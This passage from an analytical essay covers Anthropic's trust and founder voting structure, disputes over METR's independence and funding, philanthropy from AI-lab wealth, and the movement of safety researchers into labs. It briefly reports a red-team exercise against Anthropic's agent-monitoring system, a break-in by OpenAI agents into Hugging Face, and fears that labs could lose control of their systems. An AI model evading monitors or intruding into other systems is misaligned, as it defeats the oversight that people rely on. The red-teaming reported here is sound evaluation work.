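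Amodei would need three other founders' support to use the Class F vote. He could then keep his own seat and fill the other two shareholder-elected seats, but he could not remove the Trust's directors. The company or a large enough group of stockholders might sue the trustees, but they would have to show that the trustees had broken the trust agreement, not merely made an expensive decision.

If the board did dismiss Amodei, it would face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, when staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Anthropic is in a stronger position in one respect, because it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and would not immediately need new investors. But it also had about 5,300 employees by September, many of whom own shares and would see within minutes, from the share price, how much the decision had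 cost them. The trustees would have a better chance of succeeding if they asked only for a delay and told staff why.

### Could the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

The founders' last resort would be to change the Trust itself. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He described Class E shares as giving employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. His conclusion is plausible but unconfirmed. Press accounts also report that Class E carries votes on limited matters, but not whether changing the Trust is one of them or how large a majority a change would need.

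The seven founders each have about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, or about 11% together. If the Class F vote also counted on a change to the Trust, they would have about 61%, which is close to any likely threshold. They would then need about one in seven of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, or just over one in three to reach three-quarters. To reach 85%, they would need about three in five, which would be much harder to get without large outside investors. These thresholds are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out any extra votes from Class E shares.

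Giving employees a say could help or hurt safety. Staff who have pledged much of their wealth to charity may care more about Anthropic's mission than its other shareholders do, and might refuse to help the founders weaken the Trust. But they might trust Amodei more than they trust four outsiders, as most of OpenAI's employees trusted Altman in 2023.

### The case for the Trust, and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for the Trust is that AI can harm people who have no contract with the company and no other way to influence it. Customers can demand a lower price or go elsewhere, but a member of the public attacked with an AI-designed weapon has no such leverage. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh that person's interests, and the Trust makes most of the directors accountable to trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

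Anthropic wanted the trustees to ensure that executives had good reasons to test models for catastrophic risks and protect them from theft, even when this meant letting a competitor release a product first. It never expected the trustees to intervene in everyday business. On this view, the Trust could work without dismissing anyone, because directors who know that the trustees can replace them will take those risks more seriously. This theory is sensible but hard to test from outside, because a board that responds to this pressure can look the same for years as one that ignores it.

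Morley and colleagues, who designed the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, defend the trustees' close ties to the company as a balance between independence and cooperation. Their role makes them a better source on how the arrangement works than on whether it is strong enough. In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not ready to recommend to others.

In the prospectus, Anthropic justifies the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Together, the founders and the Trust can resist investors who want faster growth at the expense of safety. The structure offers less protection if the founders become reckless, which is when an independent body would matter most. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the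 company warned investors that their interests might differ from those of the Trust and the founders. The Trust's interests could also differ from the founders'.

Critics complained for years that Anthropic advertised the Trust without publishing its agreement. They asked the company to release the text, or at least to let an independent reader examine it in confidence and report any serious concerns. The request was reasonable because the summaries omitted details that determine the trustees' power, including the supermajority needed to overrule them and the shareholding needed to sue them. Bilanz still described the Trust as opaque shortly before the full filing appeared, though the prospectus has made the share classes much clearer.

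Others doubt that the trustees know enough about the AI risks they are meant to guard against. Mowshowitz called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise it wants on the Trust, but no alignment specialist has served since Christiano left. The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, an economist and an astrophysicist.

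The trustees can ask for expert advice, and Stubbs at least has long experience judging scientific evidence. People from outside the field may also be more independent, since many alignment researchers have worked at Anthropic, have friends there, or depend on donors who own its shares. But trustees who rely on the company's own staff to explain a model's risks will struggle to tell when those staff are wrong. An alignment researcher without such ties would be an obvious candidate for the empty seat.

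## Evaluators and charities funded from lab shares

Trustees, regulators and journalists mostly have to rely on a lab's own staff to learn how dangerous a frontier model is. Independent evaluators can give them a second opinion. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models and reviews their developers' safety practices.

Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 proposing that outside evaluators work inside the labs. Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR that month, and Protos reported that it would give METR access to staff and internal transcripts. Two days after Amodei's essay, Kevin Bass, a Substack writer who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), said that Amodei had proposed METR for the role and that METR was not independent at all. He claimed that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7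 billion into Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures paid for METR and most of the groups around it. He argued that METR therefore could not risk harming Anthropic. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," Bass wrote, and he called for Congress to investigate. His post soon had nearly 5 million views.

### From Anthropic's shares to METR

Bass's accusation combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

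| Bass's claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna gave Anthropic shares to a charity | Documented | Moskovitz and the couple's spokesperson both confirm it |
| The charity is Good Ventures | Partly documented | Moskovitz called it "our foundation", but the latest tax filing does not name Anthropic |
| The shares are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unsupported | They were worth at most $7.7 billion in September 2026, and the filing shows $10.1 billion in assets |
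| Good Ventures' money keeps METR going | Unsupported | METR's published list of supporters does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving |
| Anthropic pays METR | Disputed | METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models |
| METR cannot afford to criticise Anthropic | Unsupported | METR has publicly rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports |
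| The same donors pay for journalism about AI risk | Documented | Coefficient Giving supplied most of one journalism charity's funding as of 2025 |

Bass's figure for the shares matches the value of a 0.8% stake, Forbes's upper limit, at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. If the rest of Good Ventures' portfolio was still worth $10.1 billion, the shares made up at most about 43% of the total. Good Ventures would then still have about $10 billion if Anthropic failed, although Bass wrote that many of METR's funders would "go under" in that case.

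Moskovitz replied that the shares brought him "no personal benefit", but Bass's main complaint was about the charities that the shares might support. Alexander Berger replied that Coefficient Giving had not received the shares. That does not answer the complaint either, because his organisation recommends how Good Ventures spends its money and will have more to give away if Good Ventures' investments rise in value. In the replies Protos reported, neither man addressed how much of the couple's money reaches METR.

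The journalism charity, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received $3.7 million from Coefficient Giving in two awards. Tarbell says that donors do not control its reporting. Bass argued that its stories frighten the public, which makes Anthropic more valuable, and that the extra value funds more stories. He offered no evidence that the stories raise Anthropic's value. Warnings about catastrophe might impress investors by making AI look powerful, but they also make strict regulation more likely, which could cost the company a great deal.

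### Who pays for METR

The supporters METR names on its website include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Good Ventures is not named, but the list ends with "many others", so its absence does not rule out a donation.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, an initiative based at TED that brings donors together. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's part at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with RAND. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than four times its Audacious funding. Protos doubled the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, but donors may have committed the money over several years, and METR may not attract as much in the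 next six months.

Some of METR's supporters have ties to Anthropic's shareholders, though Bass's post did not mention them. One is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Eric Schmidt's reported stake in Anthropic is larger than the highest estimate of Moskovitz and Tuna's. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first investment round.

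METR's list gives no amounts, so it does not show how much of the $71 million came from people who own Anthropic shares. METR's exposure also depends on how much of those donors' wealth is in the shares. Suppose such donors supply a quarter of METR's income and hold 40% of their wealth in Anthropic. If the shares became worthless and the donors cut all their giving in proportion to their losses, METR would lose a tenth of its income, a serious loss but not one that would threaten its existence. Bass's claim that METR cannot survive without Anthropic would be right only if both fractions were close to one.

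METR has an older tie to Open Philanthropy through the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit. METR began as the center's evaluations team and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022, and not all of that funding would have gone to the evaluations team. The full amount is roughly 2% of what METR raised in six months of 2026.

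According to its conflict policy, as quoted by Protos, METR has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. METR's *Why donate?* says that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its founder, Beth Barnes, described an earlier rule that allowed such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

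The stricter rule prevents the most obvious conflict, but employees' money could still reach METR indirectly. METR's supporters include the Astralis Foundation and a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names both organisations as likely recipients of Anthropic employees' gifts. If an employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers then choose METR, METR benefits from Anthropic's success even though the employee did not direct the money there.

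A list of donors with amounts would settle much of this argument. METR treats some funding information as confidential, under a policy that sorts information about funding, lab relationships and unreleased models into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, and keeping their names from the staff who test models could protect those staff from pressure. But outsiders cannot check for conflicts of interest when they don't know who the donors are.

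Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, shows that fuller disclosure is possible. Its *Funders* lists the size and date of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and two grants worth $3.3 million earlier that year. Bass's argument would have been stronger against Epoch, because Coefficient Giving funds Epoch directly.

The same is true of Redwood Research, a safety group that received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. A donor who owns Anthropic shares might profit from a harsh report on OpenAI, because the two companies compete. This is a good reason for Redwood to disclose its funding, but it isn't evidence that Redwood's findings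 were wrong.

Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of the labs was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with the labs' worth. This worry is broader than Bass's and applies even if everyone is honest. If the price of AI shares collapsed, evaluators could lose much of their income just as struggling labs were looking for safety work to cut.

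### Access that a lab can withdraw

METR would need the labs' cooperation even if none of its donors held lab shares. The companies let it use their models for free, which it describes as "significant free tokens", and it needs this access for both research and evaluations. Barnes listed the access among METR's possible conflicting incentives. METR could pay to use a released model, but it can't test an unreleased one without the lab's permission.

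Labs sometimes refuse outside evaluation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A lab that can turn away a well-known institute can also turn away a charity, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report has to consider whether the company will invite it back. More funding, or funding from more independent sources, doesn't change that.

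Friendships can also make evaluators reluctant to criticise, and the field is still small enough that such friendships are common. An evaluator may find it harder to accuse friends of carelessness than to offend a foundation. In 2024 METR's website had a profile of Holden Karnofsky, which disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that many of its employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community".

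METR's publications are the best evidence about whether these pressures have silenced it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report to reflect changes the two had discussed.

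These findings are hard to reconcile with Bass's claim that METR cannot afford to harm Anthropic. METR could still have a milder bias, because an evaluator can criticise a company's reasoning while accepting its reassuring conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, summarised a later METR review as questioning Anthropic's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR may have been right on both points, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know.

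METR's largest study of Anthropic made this problem worse. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic staff, to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before. On 5 November it published an estimate that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that number very uncertain too.

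Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

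McCandlish's second reason is serious, because a report on dangerous acceleration should not help other labs accelerate. But METR's independence matters more when the public can't check the data. Anthropic could have let a few outside readers with no ties to METR or the labs see the full version in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusions, without revealing the technical details to competitors.

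METR did treat some of Anthropic's evidence sceptically. Anthropic employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR dismissed their answers as very weak evidence. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra also said publicly that the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to volunteer that at such a time.

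However, Anthropic was about to sell shares, and the report's finding that it had doubled its rate of progress might have delighted investors even though it alarmed safety researchers. The report is therefore a poor test of whether METR would publish something that hurt Anthropic's share price. A better test would be a finding that Anthropic's models were less capable or less reliable than customers believed.

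McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes him as calling the study "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea". It also illustrates why the terms matter, because an evaluator can tell the public only what the lab allows if the lab chooses the evaluator, can end its access and decides what it may publish.

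### The labs and their staff as donors

Bass's accusation concerned a couple who made their fortune from Facebook, but the labs and their employees may soon have far more to give. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares. The Associated Press story carried by WFTV valued the pledged shares at $112 billion at the listing price. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, so the pledge is worth about 14 times that total.

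| Source | What it consists of | Approximate value | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | A pledge to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the listing price | Each founder |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | A plan to set aside 5% of the company's shares | $75 billion at the listing price | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | A 26% stake in OpenAI, which it already owned in October 2025 | $130 billion at that time | The Foundation's directors |

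The table lists promises and shareholdings, not grants. The founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion in early 2026, according to Transformer. Its value has roughly tripled since, though no founder has pledged a larger percentage, and it could fall just as quickly. The founders planned to sell about $2 billion of shares in the listing, which would cover less than 2% of the pledge's current value even if they gave it all away.

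Anthropic announced its fund in October 2026. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, a structure that lets it give to charities or pay people directly. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It has suggested spending some of the money on AI's effects on jobs, and expects much of its safety research to continue inside the company. The fund may therefore do a lot of good without adding much to outside safety groups' funding.

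Amodei has cited the fund as one of the costly things Anthropic has done for the public, along with delaying a powerful model. Setting aside 5% of the company is expensive for its other shareholders, but because Anthropic owns the fund, it will be able to choose which causes and organisations benefit. A foundation with an independent board would give the company less influence over groups that might later need to criticise it.

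The $130 billion figure for the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is out of date. Olson describes it as based on OpenAI's current valuation, but it assumes a valuation of $500 billion. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by the spring of 2026, the same percentage would be worth about $220 billion, minus any dilution. Bret Taylor announced in October 2025 that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to future spending on health and on protecting society against risks from AI.

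Donations from Anthropic's other employees are less certain, and many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Anthropic matches their donations with its own non-voting shares. Under a programme for early employees, it gave three shares for every one donated, so a gift of $1 million in shares could provide a charity with $4 million. The company says roughly half its staff take part in matching.

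Many Anthropic employees who donate will probably favour causes connected with effective altruism. Transformer found that nearly 30 of the company's employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff and not typical of their colleagues, but they may be more likely to give away large sums.

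Berger told Semafor that new AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had earlier estimated a similar figure of at least $37 billion. Both are projections, and most of the money would go to causes other than AI safety. But even 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised in its record half-year, so small changes in these donors' preferences could decide which safety groups grow.

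Effective altruists had previously expected to spend Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, but FTX's collapse left charities without grants they had counted on. Money from Anthropic is safer in one respect. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio pointed out that a bankruptcy court would have no reason to reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry later collapsed. A charity can also sell donated shares immediately for cash, whose value does not depend on Anthropic, although it may still hope for another gift.

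### Will the money reach groups that want to stop the labs?

Some safety groups want to make frontier AI development safer, and others want to halt it. An employee who gives Anthropic shares to an evaluator may both help the company and reduce risk, but one who gives them to a campaign to stop frontier training is funding something that could destroy most of their own wealth and their colleagues' jobs. Transformer quotes a forum user who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

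Karnofsky led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends that labs hire independent bodies to review their safety claims. He noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do those reviews. The policy also requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A charity that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares arguably has such an interest, especially if it expects more of them. More giving by employees may therefore leave fewer evaluators who qualify, unless evaluators refuse their money, as METR does.

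In the same post, Karnofsky argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". He has a sensible case, since a lab is much more likely to adopt an easy safeguard than a burdensome one, and a safeguard that every lab uses may prevent more harm than a pause that none accepts. But if the models are improving faster than anyone can make them safe, the most important measure might be to slow down, and a donor who follows his advice will never fund that. Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, which suggests that even Anthropic now sees limits to measures that don't slow it down.

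PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, says the problem already exists. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving's main donors have a charity that owns Anthropic shares, so the accusation is consistent with the incentives. But a refusal could also reflect an ordinary disagreement about tactics. Even with no financial stake in Anthropic, Coefficient Giving could believe that public protest will fail or will make governments less willing to listen to more moderate proposals.

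Past grants do little to separate these explanations. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, and Transformer now counts MIRI among the groups unlikely to receive much of Anthropic's wealth. But that grant came four years before Anthropic existed, when MIRI was mainly a research institute, so it is not evidence of how shareholders treat groups that want to stop the labs. A better test would compare safety funders who own lab shares with similar funders who do not. Elmore's explanation would look much stronger if only the shareholders turned PauseAI US down, whereas rejections from both sets of funders would more likely reflect doubts about PauseAI US's methods.

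Tallinn's behaviour counts against the strongest version of her charge. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause although he had invested in Anthropic two years earlier, so his stake did not keep him from publicly asking the lab to pause. But he was already rich and had worried about AI for years before he invested, so he may be a poor guide to how hundreds of newly wealthy employees will behave.

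Berger has publicly addressed the wider concern that too few people control too much money. He expects Coefficient Giving to grow but said that there was "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches". That room may not help PauseAI US much if most of the other new donors also work for labs. Transformer, which reported Elmore's accusation, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Coefficient Giving's funding evidently does not prevent recipients from publishing criticism of it, though one article does a donor far less harm than a successful campaign against frontier AI would.

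Campaign groups that want to stop the labs could lose influence even if nobody cut their funding. Suppose they receive $20 million of the $200 million that donors spend on AI safety each year. If lab employees then add $800 million for evaluators and technical research and nothing for the campaigners, the campaigners' share falls from 10% to 2%. The campaigners could still pay their staff, but evaluators could offer higher salaries, hire more of the field's best people and send more experts to speak to governments. Politicians who ask safety researchers for advice would then hear mostly from people who work with the labs.

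Donors who want to avoid this could give part of their money to a fund whose managers own no lab shares and have no plans to work at a lab. The managers would need permission to support groups the donors dislike, and a fixed budget for several years so that donors could not withdraw the money after the first embarrassing campaign. Lab employees could still give the rest to whatever they preferred. An employee who believes that Anthropic should exist might find such a gift uncomfortable, but it would take only part of their donations and would guard against the possibility that they are wrong.

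## Did the funding move alignment researchers into labs?

MIRI and FHI dominated AI safety in 2014, but by the end of 2024 FHI had closed and MIRI had ended its technical alignment programme. In 2025, the three main labs employed about 85 technical safety researchers, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count published on the forum LessWrong.

Safety funders could have contributed to this change in four ways. They could have paid for safety jobs at a lab. Their backing could have made such jobs respectable, as Open Philanthropy hoped when it recommended the OpenAI grant. Organisations they funded could have advised people to apply. And donors, grantees and lab staff who already knew one another could have recruited their friends.

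Alignment researchers might also have moved into labs without any donors. The labs had the largest models and the computers needed to experiment on them, and they could pay far more than a charity or a university. Deep learning's success gave alignment researchers a reason to study the systems that labs were building, even if they had once expected powerful AI to work differently.

| Possible cause | When researchers should have moved | Which labs should have gained them |
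|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI grant's money | From 2017 to about 2020 | OpenAI more than DeepMind |
| Legitimacy from the grant | Some years after 2017 | OpenAI first, then others |
| Career advice | Whenever advisers recommended labs | Every lab they recommended |
| Personal networks | At any time, even before the grant | Labs where friends already worked |
| Access to models and computing | As the best models became too expensive for universities | Every lab with large models |
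| Pay | As the labs grew richer | The labs that paid most |
| The success of deep learning | From the mid-2010s | Every lab, and universities too |

Several of these causes would have much the same effect, so no headcount can separate them all. The effect of the OpenAI grant is the easiest to test because the grant had a definite date and a single recipient.

### Counting the researchers

Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, so every figure is partly a guess.

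| Date | DeepMind | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 3–4 | 0.5–1.5, including Google Brain | AI Impacts' estimate |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | Outside count from web pages, publications, LinkedIn and questions to staff |
| 2023 | – | About 20 | A team leader's figure for OpenAI's main alignment team |
| 2024 | 30–50 | – | A figure from DeepMind's own safety researchers |
| 2025 | 30 | 15 | Outside count from staff pages, LinkedIn and research output |

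The same person made the 2022 and 2025 counts. His 2022 count was about 300 technical researchers in the whole field. He at first put five each at DeepMind and OpenAI, then doubled both numbers after readers commented. His 2025 count was 604. For that count, he looked at each organisation's staff and publications and then made what he called "an intuitive guess". He included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and acknowledged that this could leave out many lab employees who work on safety some of the time.

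DeepMind's own figures suggest that the outside counts are too low. In 2024, its safety researchers said their teams had 30 to 50 members, depending on who was included, after growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Those figures imply 16 to 26 members at the end of 2022, compared with 10 in the outside count.

Estimates of the field's early size are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assumes in its charts that every organisation has always had as many safety researchers as it has now, so it counts 30 at DeepMind in 2010. It puts the whole field at about 50 people in 2015. One reader who was around at the time guessed 30 at most, and the author agreed that his estimate was too high.

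Grouped by type, the 2025 entries place 14% of the field's technical researchers at the three main labs, about 22% in university groups and 8% at the British government's AI Security Institute. The rest, more than half, worked mainly at non-profits, start-ups and training programmes. If the count missed half of the labs' researchers, the labs' true share was about 25%.

The labs may have had a similar share a decade earlier. AI Impacts' estimates for the end of 2016 add up to 3.5 to 5.5 researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. If the whole field had about 30 people, the labs had 12% to 18% of it. The comparison is rough because the two estimates define safety research differently. But the labs' safety teams grew perhaps twentyfold while the rest of the field grew about as fast, which suggests that the labs did not simply take researchers from everywhere else.

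Safety researchers also became a smaller part of OpenAI. A reader of the later count quoted figures of about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025. Ten safety researchers would have been about 3% of the staff in 2021, and 15 were 0.5% in 2025. Even if the count missed half of the safety researchers, OpenAI hired other people much faster.

### DeepMind grew without a grant

DeepMind never received a grant like OpenAI's and, as part of Google, did not need one, but it still started a safety group. Business Insider named three early recruits, Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega. They were probably among the three or four researchers whom AI Impacts counted at the end of 2016, several months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI.

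If the grant had been decisive, OpenAI's safety staff should have outgrown DeepMind's in the following years. The 2022 count lists 10 people at each lab, which would mean that OpenAI had caught up from a lower starting point. But DeepMind's own figures give at least 16 researchers at the end of that year, which suggests that OpenAI was still behind. The 2022 count may have missed people at OpenAI too, so the safest conclusion is that the two teams were roughly similar in size. That is hard to reconcile with the grant having had a large effect.

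OpenAI's 2022 figure also leaves out researchers who had left to found or join Anthropic. If the grant brought some of them to OpenAI, the comparison with DeepMind understates the grant's effect.

DeepMind is a good comparison for judging the effect of the grant, but a poor one for judging the effect of safety philanthropy as a whole. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, a former DeepMind director, and others, and Leike was a research associate at FHI. Personal networks therefore brought people and ideas from charitable safety organisations to DeepMind without Open Philanthropy buying a board seat there, and similar networks could have done the same for OpenAI.

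DeepMind also had everything the rival explanations require, including large models, plenty of computing power, Google's salaries and a co-founder who took the risks seriously. When its safety team advertised for staff, it argued that DeepMind was one of the places most likely to develop AGI, so safety measures developed there were especially likely to be used. An applicant could find that argument persuasive without knowing about Open Philanthropy.

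### Who moved, and when

The best-known researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it cannot have caused their moves. It may have encouraged them to stay, since they now had a friend on the board, but there is no public evidence that either was about to leave.

Christiano's presence may have attracted others. In the forum discussion of what became of OpenAI's board seat, one participant recalled thinking the grant was an April Fools' joke because OpenAI seemed so clearly harmful. The participant worried less after learning that Christiano and other trusted people had joined OpenAI, but the worries returned when Christiano left. If others in the field reacted the same way, a respected colleague's decision to work at a lab may have improved its reputation more than a donor's endorsement did.

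Christiano left industry for a non-profit and later joined the US government, so he would fall into different categories in headcounts taken a few years apart.

Leike moved between labs, from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he helped lead the "Superalignment" team, and then to Anthropic in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he was not the first leader to leave OpenAI for Anthropic over safety, and that Anthropic had benefited most from researchers' worries about reckless employers. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over similar concerns. A reputation for caution can therefore help a lab recruit even if no donor pays for its safety work.

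Anthropic's growth in safety research also overstates its effect on the industry, because some of that growth came from these moves between labs. When Leike, an experienced alignment researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic, the total number of alignment researchers at the two labs did not change, although he may have been able to do better work at Anthropic.

Anthropic does some of its recruiting through the effective altruism movement. Transformer found that three of the Anthropic employees who registered for the movement's San Francisco conference were recruiters. It also found a 2019 blog post by co-founder Ben Mann called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Safety donors have paid for much of the movement's work, so their money probably helps Anthropic find staff. However, Anthropic is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily send recruiters to a conference that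 donors hadn't funded.

Holden Karnofsky moved from the funder to a lab when he joined Anthropic in early 2025. A year later he led the revision of the company's safety policy, which may have given him more influence over a lab's safety practices than his single vote on OpenAI's board had. But his career is weak evidence that funding moves researchers into labs, because he was a grant-maker rather than an alignment researcher, he became interested in AI risk without a grant, and his wife was Anthropic's president.

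Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellows would provide better evidence, because most of them received its money before choosing an employer. A researcher could compare their later jobs with those of applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship. If many more of the fellows had gone to labs, the money or the contacts that came with it would be a likely reason. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

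### 80,000 Hours and its job board

Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the work of 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that lists jobs in which it thinks people could do good. For years the list included jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under the heading of AI safety, so an organisation that safety donors supported was directing applicants to the labs.

Some people in the field had complained about this before 2024. One critic told 80,000 Hours staff that certain listings on their job board looked like lobbying or engineering support rather than safety research, and that the board did not warn applicants about the companies' records. He thought the labs were racing one another and that safety advisers should not supply them with talent.

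The argument became much more public after safety staff left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. That July, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) accused the company of being manipulative, reckless and unwilling to give safety work the priority it needed. Raemon conceded that working there might make sense for some people, but thought effective altruist organisations should not go out of their way to help OpenAI recruit. Raemon also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, though with less confidence.

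The manager of the job board replied that he, too, had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing an AI catastrophe. But he said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. The board was meant to show people jobs in which they could work on an important problem or gain useful experience, including some at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. 80,000 Hours had already narrowed its OpenAI listings to direct safety work and information security, which includes protecting models from theft, and it still thought talented people could do a lot of good in those roles.

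Another participant, who organised AI safety groups, answered that readers would take a listing as an endorsement even if 80,000 Hours didn't intend it as one. He considered telling people not to trust its advice until it added warnings. He also claimed that OpenAI's whole safety team had resigned. He then corrected himself but still thought the listings needed a warning.

The manager had the better argument about individual jobs. A security engineer who makes it harder to steal a model may reduce risk even at a careless company, and refusing to list the job would not make the company more careful. But the critics were right that a trusted adviser's list affects more than the few people who find jobs through it. Students learn from it which employers the field respects, and many will never read the disclaimer that the list is not an endorsement.

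Neither side knew how many people had joined a lab because of the 80,000 Hours job board. An applicant who found an OpenAI job there might otherwise have found it on OpenAI's website. Asking lab employees where they first heard of their jobs, and what they would otherwise have done, would give at least a rough answer. Any effect would be due to safety philanthropy in general rather than the OpenAI grant, since 80,000 Hours also recommended other labs and could have done so even if Open Philanthropy had never funded OpenAI.

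### Leaving the labs

OpenAI lost several well-known safety researchers in 2024. One of its critics told Fortune (2024) in August that people focused on the safety of AGI were "being increasingly marginalized" there. In February 2026, CNN (2026) reported that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, created in 2024 to promote the company's goal of benefiting all of humanity. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

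Another group left in the late summer of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told the reporter that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation.

Two other researchers went to METR. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he blamed competition for pushing every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He wanted to inform the public from outside because he feared a company could lose control of its systems without anyone else finding out. Benton also wanted companies to disclose accidents and near-misses, and to have independent assessors check that they met minimum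 safety standards, according to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026).

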